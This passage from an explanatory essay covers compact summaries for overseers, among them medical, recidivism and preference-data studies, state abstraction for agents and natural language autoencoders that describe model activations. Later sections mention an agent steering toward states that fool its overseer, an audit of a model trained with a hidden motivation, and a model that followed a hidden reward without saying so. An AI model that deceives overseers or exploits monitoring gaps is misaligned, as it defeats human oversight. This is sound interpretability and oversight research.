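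When the researchers cut the network's score into five levels, as many as the grade has, it still explained 15% of the variation in pain, so the number of levels was not what limited the grade. The two five-level measures agreed on only 49% of knees. A five-level summary can clearly hold most of what the network found, but nobody knows what to call the levels, because the researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used.

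This could affect who gets a knee replacement, because surgeons more often operate on knees that look badly damaged. The researchers simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe disease. Using the network's score instead of the grade, with the same number of knees counted as severe, raised the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible from 11% to 22%. The data don't show whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

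### Who produced the target

The results of the two studies may differ because people produced the first target using the same vocabulary that the model had to use. A radiologist decides on a grade by looking for bone spurs, narrowing and a few other changes, so once those findings are known, the rest of the image adds little. The birds in the last section are a more extreme case, since each species had a fixed profile of attributes. Pain, the second target, doesn't depend on what radiologists have words for, so a list of their findings may leave out a source of pain.

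The explanation is plausible, but the two studies alone can't establish it. The targets also differ in how predictable they are from an X-ray. When the pain researchers trained the same kind of network to predict the grade, it explained 87% of the variation in the grade, compared with 16% of the variation in pain. The study by Koh's team also has no equivalent of the racial difference, the measure on which the grade looked worst.

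Other cases suggest that named features can miss much of a signal even when it comes from human decisions. Judges decide who goes to jail, but nobody gave them a list of facial features to use, and in the mug-shot study all the named features together explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions. Named features seem to capture more when people used named properties to reach their verdict. For an overseer, a short form will therefore probably reproduce the verdicts of reviewers who follow a written checklist, but it is much less certain to predict which actions cause harm.

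### Two facts and a commercial risk score

A very short list of named facts can predict recidivism, a return to crime after an arrest or a sentence, as well as much longer lists do, even though no one assigns that outcome from a checklist. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate the risk. It has been used to assess more than a million offenders since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with simpler methods on records from Broward County, Florida, which show whether each defendant reoffended within two years.

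Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS's predictions were correct for 65.4% of defendants. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was correct for 66.6% using seven features. Another regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions performed almost identically to COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Its maker, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six, and that most of the 137 items describe a defendant's needs and play no part in the prediction. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that the company's documentation describes the general score as a weighted sum of two ages and three subscales, which cover criminal involvement, education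 and work, and substance abuse. The subscales draw on 26 questionnaire items, so it is fairer to compare the two facts with about 28 inputs.

equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their two-feature model on the same data, which can make a model look too accurate. A later experiment makes this an unlikely explanation for the good results of short lists. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, fitted a regression to 6,214 of the Broward defendants, using only sex, age, current charge and past offences, and tested it on 1,000 others. It was right 68% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. All the defendants came from one county, though, so the result may not carry over to other places.

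COMPAS uses named inputs and, unlike a neural network, is opaque only because the company keeps its formula secret. A better test is to give a complex machine-learning model the same records. *Interpretable, Fair & Accurate Machine Learning for Crim. Recid. Prediction* (2020) did this with data from Florida and Kentucky, for six types of crime and two time spans. Several interpretable models predicted as well as the opaque ones and better than COMPAS. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of this literature, likewise found that logistic regression performs about as well as more complex methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees.

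A short list also has practical advantages in court. Rudin and colleagues note that a judge could memorise some of the simple models and apply them without a calculator. They also found many people in Broward County with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores. Typing errors could explain this, or the score could be working as intended, but nobody outside the company can tell without the formula. If a score used only two facts, a defendant could check both.

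### Enough facts, or too little to find

If a short list of features predicts as well as a long one, the short list may keep everything useful, or there may have been hardly anything useful to keep. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) quotes the more pessimistic view of Dressel and Farid's result, that "there's no signal" for a more sophisticated algorithm to find. The accuracy figures give this some support. In the sample of 1,000 defendants, 48% reoffended, so always predicting "no" would have been right 52% of the time. COMPAS was only about 13 percentage points more accurate.

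Both readings can be true. The pessimistic one is about I(Y; X), the information that the available records contain about reoffending, which seems to be small. The claim that age and criminal record are sufficient is about I(Y; X | T), the information that the rest of the records would add to those two. I(Y; X | T) can't be larger than I(Y; X), so when the records contain little information about reoffending, any summary of them loses little in absolute terms. Dividing the summary's improvement in accuracy by the opaque model's improvement corrects for this, but when the opaque model improves accuracy only slightly, the resulting share is hard to estimate. Here, a difference of one percentage point in accuracy, which could easily arise by chance in 1,000 cases, changes the share by about eight points.

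Researchers can test whether the records contained too little information by adding facts. Lin and colleagues had two other datasets, one of 311 people under correctional supervision and one of 1,954 people on probation. The short version of each case gave age, sex and the number of past arrests. The long version replaced the number of arrests with ten risk factors, including criminal history, education, work and substance use. The longer version hardly changed how often a regression's yes-or-no predictions were right, but it improved the regression's ranking of people by risk, as measured by the AUC.

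The two results are consistent because reoffending was uncommon in these datasets, at 29% and 9%. Very few people had an estimated risk above one half, so the best yes-or-no prediction was "no" for almost everyone, whatever else the list contained. H doesn't help the overseer at c = 0.2 for the same reason. The additional facts are valuable for a different decision, such as when a probation service can closely supervise only the riskiest tenth of its clients.

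A simpler formula can give less reliable probabilities than a complex one, even when both use the same facts. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalyzed Dressel and Farid's data to check whether the forecasts were calibrated, so that, for example, about 30% of people given a 30% risk reoffend. Boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, were slightly better calibrated than logistic regression on the same seven features. Bansak argues that calibration matters because courts weigh consequences that differ from case to case, and so have no single threshold. A table of risks by age and record could probably recover some of the lost calibration without any new facts.

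Route Fifty also reports that Sharad Goel, one of Lin's co-authors, thinks judges have far more information than any of these lists contain, including testimony and statements from attorneys, and that the extra information can make their predictions worse by letting biases in. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the regression benefited from the longer descriptions, but online volunteers gained little or nothing from them. In the probation data, the half of people the volunteers considered riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison, compared with 80% for the regression.

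Recidivism is thus a counterexample to the idea that named features can recover a target only if the target was made from them. But it was an easier test than the knee test. The pain network was given X-ray pixels, where it could pick up patterns without names, whereas the recidivism models were given tables of named facts, which left no way for a pattern like H to enter. The recidivism studies show that a long list of named features can often be cut to a short one, as the argument about noisy outcomes would suggest, but they don't show what a network could have learned from a recording of the hearing.

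### What people prefer in a chatbot's answer

Language models offer a test with much richer inputs. Developers train chatbots partly on *preference data*, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model* is a network that learns to predict these choices. People generally choose without a checklist, so their choices, like the judges' decisions, come from judgement without a fixed vocabulary.

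Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, looked for a few nameable features that predict the choices. They analysed seven datasets with the following method:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that reflect its content. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's gives a description of how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this difference in terms of 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
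3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what sets the answers apart, for example "uses emojis".
4. Another language model applies the description to 300 new pairs. If its judgements don't correlate significantly with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature's label.
5. A logistic regression predicts people's choices from the features.

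For comparison, the researchers trained a reward model with three billion parameters on the same choices. They also fitted a regression to the embeddings without the autoencoder. The table gives the AUC for each of the five datasets with separate figures, and the share of the reward model's improvement over chance that the 32 features achieved.

| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | 32 features | Share captured |
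|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes on a public chatbot comparison site) | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM (conversations about values and controversies) | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment (answers written to reflect different values) | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit (votes on comments) | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

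Named features capture 67% of the signal on average, which is impressive for about four active features per pair, but the share varies widely between datasets. On LMArena, a handful of features do nearly as well as the reward model, while on HH-RLHF they miss most of the signal that the reward model captures. All five targets come from people's choices, so the source of the target can't explain this difference.

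The embeddings account for much of the loss. On average, the AUC falls from 0.766 for the reward model to 0.703 for the embeddings and 0.672 for the features, so about two thirds of the loss occurs before the autoencoder produces any features. The embeddings describe the answers without the prompt, so it is hard to tell from them whether an answer suits the question. On HH-RLHF, adding terms that combine the prompt with the answer raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. When Movva and colleagues increased the number of features from 32 to 128, the predictions did not improve.

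These shares apply only to questions of taste and opinion. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness might dominate the choices there and embeddings probably don't capture it. Correctness is easy to name as a feature, but checking it can take as much work as solving the problem.

### Whether the features are really named

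The regression uses the autoencoder's values for each feature, which may differ from those a person would enter after reading the label. Across all seven datasets, the average correlation between a feature's values and a language model's judgements from the label was 0.33. About 20 of the 32 features had a significant correlation. With 300 pairs, a correlation can be significant but too weak for anyone to work out the feature's values from its name.

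Three outside researchers rated the labels of 47 predictive features, and a majority found all 47 clear and 41 helpful. But they only judged whether the labels would be easy to apply, and didn't apply them to new pairs and compare the results. Community Alignment provides better evidence because some people wrote down why they preferred an answer. According to a language model's classification, 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. So the features are related to people's reasons, but a form that people fill in from the labels might capture less than 67% of the signal.

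Inverse Constitutional AI, a method by Arduin Findeis and colleagues (2025), starts with principles written in words instead. A language model reads individual pairs of answers and proposes principles that could explain which answer was chosen. The method groups similar proposals, tests them and keeps a short list. A language model then judges which answer in each pair fits each principle better. These judgments supply the summary's values, so information can enter the summary only through a named principle, or at least through a language model's reading of it.

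Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from their method with the ten leading principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. After controlling for answer length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. When both sets were in the same regression, 34 features and 21 principles were significant. The principles did better on one dataset about safety, PKU-SafeRLHF, with eight significant predictors against four. They tended to be broad, such as "directly answers the user's question with specifics", and on LMArena they missed the two largest effects, for formatting and for refusals. These counts don't measure how much of the signal each set captures, because one broad principle could predict more than several narrow features.

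A developer might want named features even if they make predictions less accurate, because names make it possible to decide that some of the signal is not worth capturing. On LMArena, for example, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, often when the other answer was unsafe. After finding this feature, the researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where it was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%, and the model's other abilities hardly changed. A more accurate opaque model would have predicted the original votes better, including the votes for unsafe answers.

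### What a match with an opaque model proves

Each of these shares, like a measured regret, depends on which model is given the full input. The 93% on LMArena is a share of what one three-billion-parameter reward model learned. Movva and colleagues also tried an eight-billion-parameter model. On Community Alignment, their largest dataset, it predicted 68.7% of choices correctly, compared with 68.6% for the smaller model. This suggests that size was not the main limit, but both models belong to the same family and were trained on the same choices. A different kind of model, or one trained on more data, might detect signal that both missed.

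The knee study shows how much the training data can matter. The researchers trained one network without any Black patients and five others on equally large but diverse sets of patients. The network without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the standard grade did, while the others averaged 4.9 times as much. The same grade therefore captures 43% of the signal when measured against the first network, but only about 20% when measured against the others.

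If a network is trained on a badly chosen target, comparing a summary with it can miss what the summary loses, even when the network learns that target perfectly. Suppose a company trains a network on past decisions by reviewers who looked only at D and B and refused every deletion without a backup. The network learns to reproduce their decisions exactly, and so does a two-line rule that uses D and B, so the summary appears to capture 100% of the signal. At c = 0.4, however, it achieves only 67% of the possible reduction in loss from actual harm, because the reviewers never used H and the network had no reason to learn it. To find that gap, the company would have to train the network on what happened after the actions ran.

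## Summaries for sequences of decisions

The summaries of knees, defendants and chatbot answers each served a single decision. An agent takes many actions in a row, and a fact that makes no difference to one decision may determine a later one.

Suppose the agent in the approval example starts with a harmless action and later proposes a deletion, and only the early part of the transcript shows whether a backup exists. The overseer approves the first action either way, so a note written for that decision can leave out whether there is a backup. With only that note, an overseer with c = 0.2 later puts the deletion's probability of harm at 0.30 and refuses it, at a loss of 0.20. If the note had included whether a backup exists, she could have approved the half of deletions that have one, reducing her average loss to 0.15.

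An overseer who can reread the transcript at every step avoids this problem, but an agent that runs on its own notes does not. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that once an agent acts on a text summary instead of its full history, it cannot use anything the summary left out. The summary therefore has to contain enough to make the current decision and to write the next summary. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) searches for a program that updates the summary at each step, keeping it as small as possible while a given agent still performs as well as it does with its full history.

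### States, policies and action values

The standard model of repeated decisions is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some *state* s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A *discount factor* g, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by gᵗ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − g), which is 10 for g = 0.9 and 100 for g = 0.99.

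The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a now and the best actions afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + g · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′), summed over all next states s′

A *state abstraction* summarizes the state by merging some states and keeping others apart. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) distinguishes five kinds by what the merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers, restates the guarantees for these abstractions for planning, which calculates the best policy from a known model, and for Q-learning, which estimates action values by trial and error.

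| What merged states must share | Does planning on merged states find a best policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and the chances of moving to each group of states | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action, if the best actions follow | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimated values may never settle |
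| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

The summary in the last row always reveals the best action, so it is decision-sufficient at every step. It is enough for someone who already knows what to do in each group of states, but it may not be enough to work out what those actions are.

Suppose an agent can work on a test copy or on the live system. In both places the best next step is to let it run, but the expected reward is 1 on the copy and 0.2 on the live system, where something may break. Choosing the live system saves time, which adds an immediate reward of 0.1. With g = 0.9, the copy is worth 0.9 · 1 = 0.90 and the live system is worth 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28. A planner who merges the two places because the best action is the same in both will expect the average reward, 0.6, in each. The copy then appears to be worth 0.54 and the live system 0.64, so the planner chooses the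 live system.

Walsh and colleagues give an example of how much more the stricter kinds of summary keep. An agent moves around a grid and can also change a colour and a counter, neither of which helps it reach the goal. The colour affects only the penalty for changing it, so a summary that preserves every action value must include the colour and both coordinates. A summary that preserves the best action and its value needs only the coordinates. One coordinate is enough to determine the best action, but planning with only that coordinate produces a worse policy.

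### The cost of merging states that are nearly alike

In practice hardly any two states have exactly the same action values. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow merged states to differ by up to e in the value of any action. A planner then solves the merged problem and applies the resulting policy to the original one. Compared with the best policy, the loss from any starting state is at most

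2e / (1 − g)²

The proof has three steps:

1. Merging adds an error of up to e at every step of the calculation. With discounting, these errors add up to at most e/(1 − g), so every action value in the merged problem is within that distance of the true one.
2. The planner may overrate the chosen action and underrate the best one by this amount, so one choice loses at most 2e/(1 − g).
3. The planner may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by up to 1/(1 − g).

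For rewards between 0 and 1 and e = 0.01, the bound at g = 0.9 is 2, and the maximum possible is 10. At g = 0.99 the bound is 200, which is above the maximum possible of 100, so it rules nothing out. At that g, the bound is useful only if e is below 0.005.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tested several small tasks with g = 0.95, where the highest possible total is 20. In one, a taxi picks up passengers and takes them to their destinations. Merging states caused no loss until e reached about 0.025, although the bound was already 20 by then. Beyond that point performance collapsed, probably because the merged states left out something the taxi needed to finish the job. In a random world with many good policies, performance fell gradually.

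But a better proof could not remove the dependence on g for every problem. In *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, Van Roy (2006) constructs cases in which the loss comes arbitrarily close to a very similar bound. In his example, a state with no penalty shares a group with many high-penalty states that the agent hardly ever visits. The planner weights all these states equally, so it assigns a high penalty to the whole group and accepts a smaller penalty at every step to stay out of it. Weighting each state by how often the agent visits it under its own policy removes one factor of 1/(1 − g), but Van Roy knows of no algorithm guaranteed to find such a solution.

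The bound also improves if someone already knows the true action values, for example from a model that reads the full state. They can average these values within each group and choose the action with the highest average. Each average is within e of the true value, so each decision loses at most 2e and the total loss is at most 2e/(1 − g). With e = 0.01, this bound is 0.2 out of 10 at g = 0.9 and 2 out of 100 at g = 0.99. Long sequences are therefore less of a problem when an opaque model has solved the task and people only want to run its policy from a short list of facts.

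An agent can also learn from experience with merged states. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2019) presents a form of Q-learning whose average loss per step eventually falls to e or less, however long each run is. This may take many runs. With 100 groups of states and runs of 100 steps, the paper's formula guarantees that the remaining loss from learning is below 0.01 per step only after about 10¹² runs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

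### Choosing concepts for a policy

None of these results requires the groups of states to have names. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) add that requirement in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. They choose k concepts from a bank of K yes-or-no concepts, and the policy takes the values of those k concepts as input instead of the state. The policy has the same structure as a concept bottleneck model, except that it outputs an action instead of a label.

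In the paper's smallest example, four states form a ring, and the agent can move left, move right or stay. States 1 and 3 give a reward of 1, and states 2 and 4 give nothing. If the only concept allowed is "the number is even", the agent stays in odd states and moves out of even ones, and its total reward averages 9.5. If the concept is "the number is divisible by 3", states 1, 2 and 4 look alike. The agent has to keep moving in all three, even though it would do better to stay in state 1, and the average drops to 9.1.

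To find a good list, Raman and colleagues measure the distance between two states as the largest difference in the value of any action:

D(s, s′) = max |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|, over all actions a

The largest distance between two states that share the same entries is the e of the bound above. Their method, *decision-relevant selection*, chooses the concepts and sets Y(s, s′) to 1 for pairs that it counts as separated and 0 for the rest, so as to minimise

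Σ D(s, s′) · (1 − Y(s, s′)), summed over all pairs of states

under four conditions:

- The list has at most k concepts.
- A pair counts as separated only if some concept on the list differs between the two states.
- A pair counts as separated only if every pair with a larger distance does too.
- At least a share ρ of the pairs with different best actions are separated.

They prove that with ρ = 0 the solution has the smallest e that any k concepts from the bank can achieve. If the estimated action values are off by up to δ, e rises by at most 4δ. In the experiments, however, they set ρ to 0.75 and dropped the third condition because it made results worse. The version they tested therefore minimises the total distance between merged pairs and could still merge a very dissimilar pair. It also considers only states that occurred in sample runs. In the video game Pong, 200,000 steps produced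 1,951 combinations of 228 concepts, out of a conceivable 2²²⁸.

Choosing the k concepts that give the best policy is NP-hard, even if the concepts are always correct and the action values are known. Raman and colleagues prove this using *weighted maximum coverage*, the hard problem of picking k sets so that the items they contain have the greatest total weight. They turn each item into a pair of states that need opposite actions. The correct action earns the item's weight, and the wrong one earns nothing. Each set becomes a concept whose value differs between the two states of every item in the set. An agent that can tell a pair apart earns the item's full weight, and one that can't earns half of it on average. The best concepts therefore correspond to the best sets, so a fast way to choose concepts would also solve the coverage problem quickly. Each run in this construction has only one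 decision, so the difficulty comes from choosing the concepts, not from the length of the sequence.

The method worked on moderate problems in less than ten minutes, despite the existence of hard cases. Raman and colleagues compared it with choosing concepts at random, choosing those whose values vary most, and choosing those that best explain the action values one at a time. The table gives its advantage over the best of these alternatives when the list contained a quarter of the bank. The last column gives results after a neural network filled in the entries and the researchers corrected a random half of them.

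| Task | Advantage with correct concepts | Advantage after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid (finding a key and opening a door) | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | None; it did worse | 4% |
| Boxing (a video game) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient | 44% | Not tested |

The percentages depend on where each scale starts. For insulin dosing, the range comes from the scores of the policies tested, so "44% better" has no clear medical meaning. The percentages also compare only ways of choosing a list, and a list can be much better than other lists but still much worse than the full state.

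The loss is clearer in CartPole, where a score of 100 means keeping the pole up for all 500 steps, as ordinary networks usually do. With only two concepts, the score was at most 38 at any level of accuracy, and concepts that were 85% accurate gave at most 43 no matter how many were used. Three concepts that were 95% accurate reached 77. Accuracy of 95% was enough for a score of 93 in MiniGrid but not for good performance in Pong or insulin dosing. When a network filled in the entries, the policy also received that network's unrounded scores, so leakage may have helped.

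In MiniGrid, the method usually included three of the four concepts for the direction the agent is facing, which two of the simpler methods ignored. Direction has no value in itself, but it determines what "move forward" will do. The method discovers this using action values from a policy that reads the full state, so someone has to train that opaque model first. The model may not need much training, since a briefly trained policy led to equally good concepts in MiniGrid.

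Raman and colleagues also tried the method on the photographs of birds, for which earlier researchers had chosen 112 of 312 attributes by hand. It selected the same 112, and with only 80 concepts it came within 0.6% of the hand-picked list's performance. But choosing the attributes that vary most also reproduced the list, and identifying a bird is a single decision, so this test provides little evidence about sequences.

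### Errors in the entries

No choice of concepts is safe if an adversary can decide where the errors fall. Raman and colleagues prove this by taking the two states with the largest distance between them and flipping, in one of them, every concept on which they differ, so that the two states have identical entries. Each concept is wrong in only one state, so every concept can be almost perfectly accurate while e is as large as possible. The average loss may remain small if that state is rare, but an agent that wants to mislead its overseer could try to bring that state about.

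Random errors are less harmful. If a concept differs between two states and its recorded value is right with probability q, independently in each, the recorded values differ with probability q² + (1 − q)². This is 0.905 for q = 0.95 and 0.745 for q = 0.85. A second version of the method uses this formula to favour lists in which several concepts separate the same pair of states. With two such concepts at 85% accuracy, at least one recorded difference remains 93% of the time. The formula is somewhat optimistic because it includes cases where both values are wrong, so the recorded values still differ but each state has the other's value.

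### Whether an agent can tell that its summary is inadequate

Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, shows that even after an agent has acted on a summary for a long time, its own record may contain no sign that the summary leaves out something important. He calls a summary adequate if it is decision-sufficient in the agent's actual environment. The agent knows which environments are possible but not which one it is in. Its record contains its observations and actions, but not the resulting losses.

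For example, suppose an agent's notes don't mention backups. If deletions without a backup destroy data, the notes are inadequate. If the hosting company keeps copies of everything, all deletions are safe and the notes are adequate. An agent that never learns what happens after a deletion will have the same record in both cases, so it can't tell from further experience whether its notes are adequate.

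More generally, let TV be the total variation distance between the records to be expected with an adequate summary and those to be expected with an inadequate one. If both are equally likely beforehand, any verdict based on the record is wrong with probability at least

(1 − TV) / 2

When the records are indistinguishable, this is one half, no better than tossing a coin. At TV = 0.6 it is still 20%.

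Huang describes three situations in which the agent can do better. If it knows which environment it is in, it can calculate whether the summary is adequate. If the summary merges nothing, it is automatically adequate. If the record includes losses, the agent may be able to estimate how much extra loss comes from using the summary, but only if it can also work out the losses of actions it didn't take.

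Otherwise someone has to check from outside. Suppose a wrong verdict costs r per decision in either direction, over T decisions. A check that reveals the truth is then worth up to

(T · r / 2) · (1 − TV)

The regret of (D, B) at c = 0.4 is r = 0.0125, on a scale where one harmful action is a loss of 1. Over 1,000 decisions, a check is then worth up to 6.25 if the record is uninformative and up to 2.5 if TV = 0.6. The formula assumes that a better rule is ready if the summary fails.

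An agent can also look for evidence as it works, by asking questions, paying for checks or trying actions that reveal more. Huang proves that the lowest expected cost of reaching a verdict with error probability δ is roughly C · log(1/δ) for small δ, provided the agent can tell all the possible environments apart from its observations. C depends on how much it costs to rule out the environments in which the verdict would be different. Reducing the error from 5% to 0.25% roughly doubles the cost. But if no action distinguishes two environments that call for opposite verdicts, the agent can't reach a reliable verdict, however many actions it takes.

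These results assume an honest and complete record. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites a finding by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party being audited cannot establish that nothing is missing, even if nobody has altered it. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent's notes omit the backups therefore needs some entries from another source, such as the hosting company's list of copies.

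## Free text as the summary of a model's internal state

An agent's notes describe the world it works in. An overseer may also want a summary of the model's internal state, such as whether it is treating a task as a test. The model's activations can contain that information, but only as thousands of numbers. People can describe more in ordinary language than in any other form, so researchers have trained language models to describe activations in it.

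The input X is now an activation vector h, the summary is a text z, and the outcome Y is what the model goes on to do. As before, the single word "refuse" can keep the decision. It is much harder to find a text that shows what the decision depends on, in words people can understand and check.

### Learning to describe by rebuilding

Nobody has a set of activations with correct descriptions to train on. *Natural language autoencoders* avoid the problem by judging a description on how well another model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One becomes the *verbalizer*, which turns an activation into text, and the other becomes the *reconstructor*, which turns text into an activation. Each training step has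 four parts:

1. Run some text through the original model, which never changes, and record the activation h at one layer and one position.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word, and let the verbalizer write several descriptions.
3. Give each description to the reconstructor, which sees nothing else and outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and reward the verbalizer for the descriptions that gave the closest estimates.

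The usual score is the share of variance recovered:

1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the mean and 1 for a perfect one. Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, which gave a score of 0.3–0.4. Training on the round trip then raised the score to 0.6–0.8 in three Claude models, with descriptions of under 500 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write).

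The descriptions can be useful. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the description of its internal state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit, the word that ended the second line. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. An AI auditor with access to such descriptions found the motivation in 12–15% of attempts without seeing the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

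But the descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate "substantial", without giving a single figure, and found that it stayed roughly flat during training. Broad themes were right more often than details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were also more likely to be true when they recurred at neighbouring positions.

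In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that rewarding true claims throughout training made the text vaguer, with phrases like "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a short final phase made the claims more accurate and the text only slightly vaguer.

People can check a claim about the input against the transcript, but they would have to examine the model to check a claim that it suspects it is being tested. A sentence making the second kind of claim is therefore readable, but it isn't a concept in the sense used here.

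Fraser-Taliente's team lists other limits. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so reading every position becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. The results also depend on the layer. In the audited model, an autoencoder near the middle revealed the hidden motivation, while one at a later layer revealed only some of the behaviours that motivation caused. The model may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

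### Correcting the text

People can correct an entry in a concept bottleneck model and see whether the decision changes accordingly. The researchers tried the same with free text. In the description of the couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, producing new endings such as "a ferocious mouse".

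In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, odd answers became much more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so the model was not just repeating a word the researchers had inserted. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

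Both edits only added to the original activation, so anything the text had omitted could still affect the answer. A stricter test is to replace the activation with one rebuilt entirely from the edited text. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an autoencoder at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. The failure in Opus doesn't prove the text omitted the plan, since the model may also store it at other layers or positions.

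### A good reconstruction can miss the decision

If the reconstructor could rebuild every activation exactly from the text, the text would lose none of the activation's information. This is stricter than predictive sufficiency, because the text must also keep details that affect no outcome, and much stricter than keeping only what one decision needs. But a reconstruction that is only good on average can still lose details needed to predict outcomes or make that decision.

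Suppose an activation consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers with mean zero, h₁ with variance 99 and h₂ with variance 1. The model refuses an action whenever h₂ is positive. Here are two possible texts:

| What the text states | Variance recovered | Decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The value of h₁ | 99 / 100 = 99% | 50% |
| Whether h₂ is positive | 0.64 / 100 = 0.64% | 100% |

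The sign of a normally distributed number with mean zero accounts for 64% of its variance. Training on reconstruction would therefore favour the first text, even though it is useless for predicting the decision. Squared error weights each direction by its variance, but the decision depends on how the later layers use that direction. A real autoencoder that recovers 60–80% of the variance could still miss a low-variance direction that determines the decision.

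In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compared matching a model's outputs with matching its activations, though without using text. They gave models stories about ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong, and trained a small network to edit the activations so that a model with one prompt would behave as if it had the other. In an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a network trained to match the output probabilities closed 47.8% of the gap between the two sets of outputs. A network trained to match the activations reproduced them better but closed only 20.4% of the gap. In a Gemma model, matching the activations could leave the outputs further from the target than making no edit.

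As an autoencoder trains, its descriptions can also become less useful even as its reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions of activations from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, named a plausible method for a maths problem or indicated when a passage was written. Both scores rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving.

A smaller experiment on the same model used an independently invented version of the round trip, called cycle-consistent activation oracles. The descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple linear probes on the activations beat the text on all six classification tasks, such as judging whether a passage was positive or in the past tense. For arithmetic problems, the text mostly contained numbers like 5, 10 or 12, whatever the answer was. On problems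 of medium difficulty, a probe could read the answer's first digit from the same position every time, so the activation contained information about the answer that the text left out.

### Recognising an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough to identify an activation. A description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as an account of someone's motives can be wrong and still make clear who the person is.

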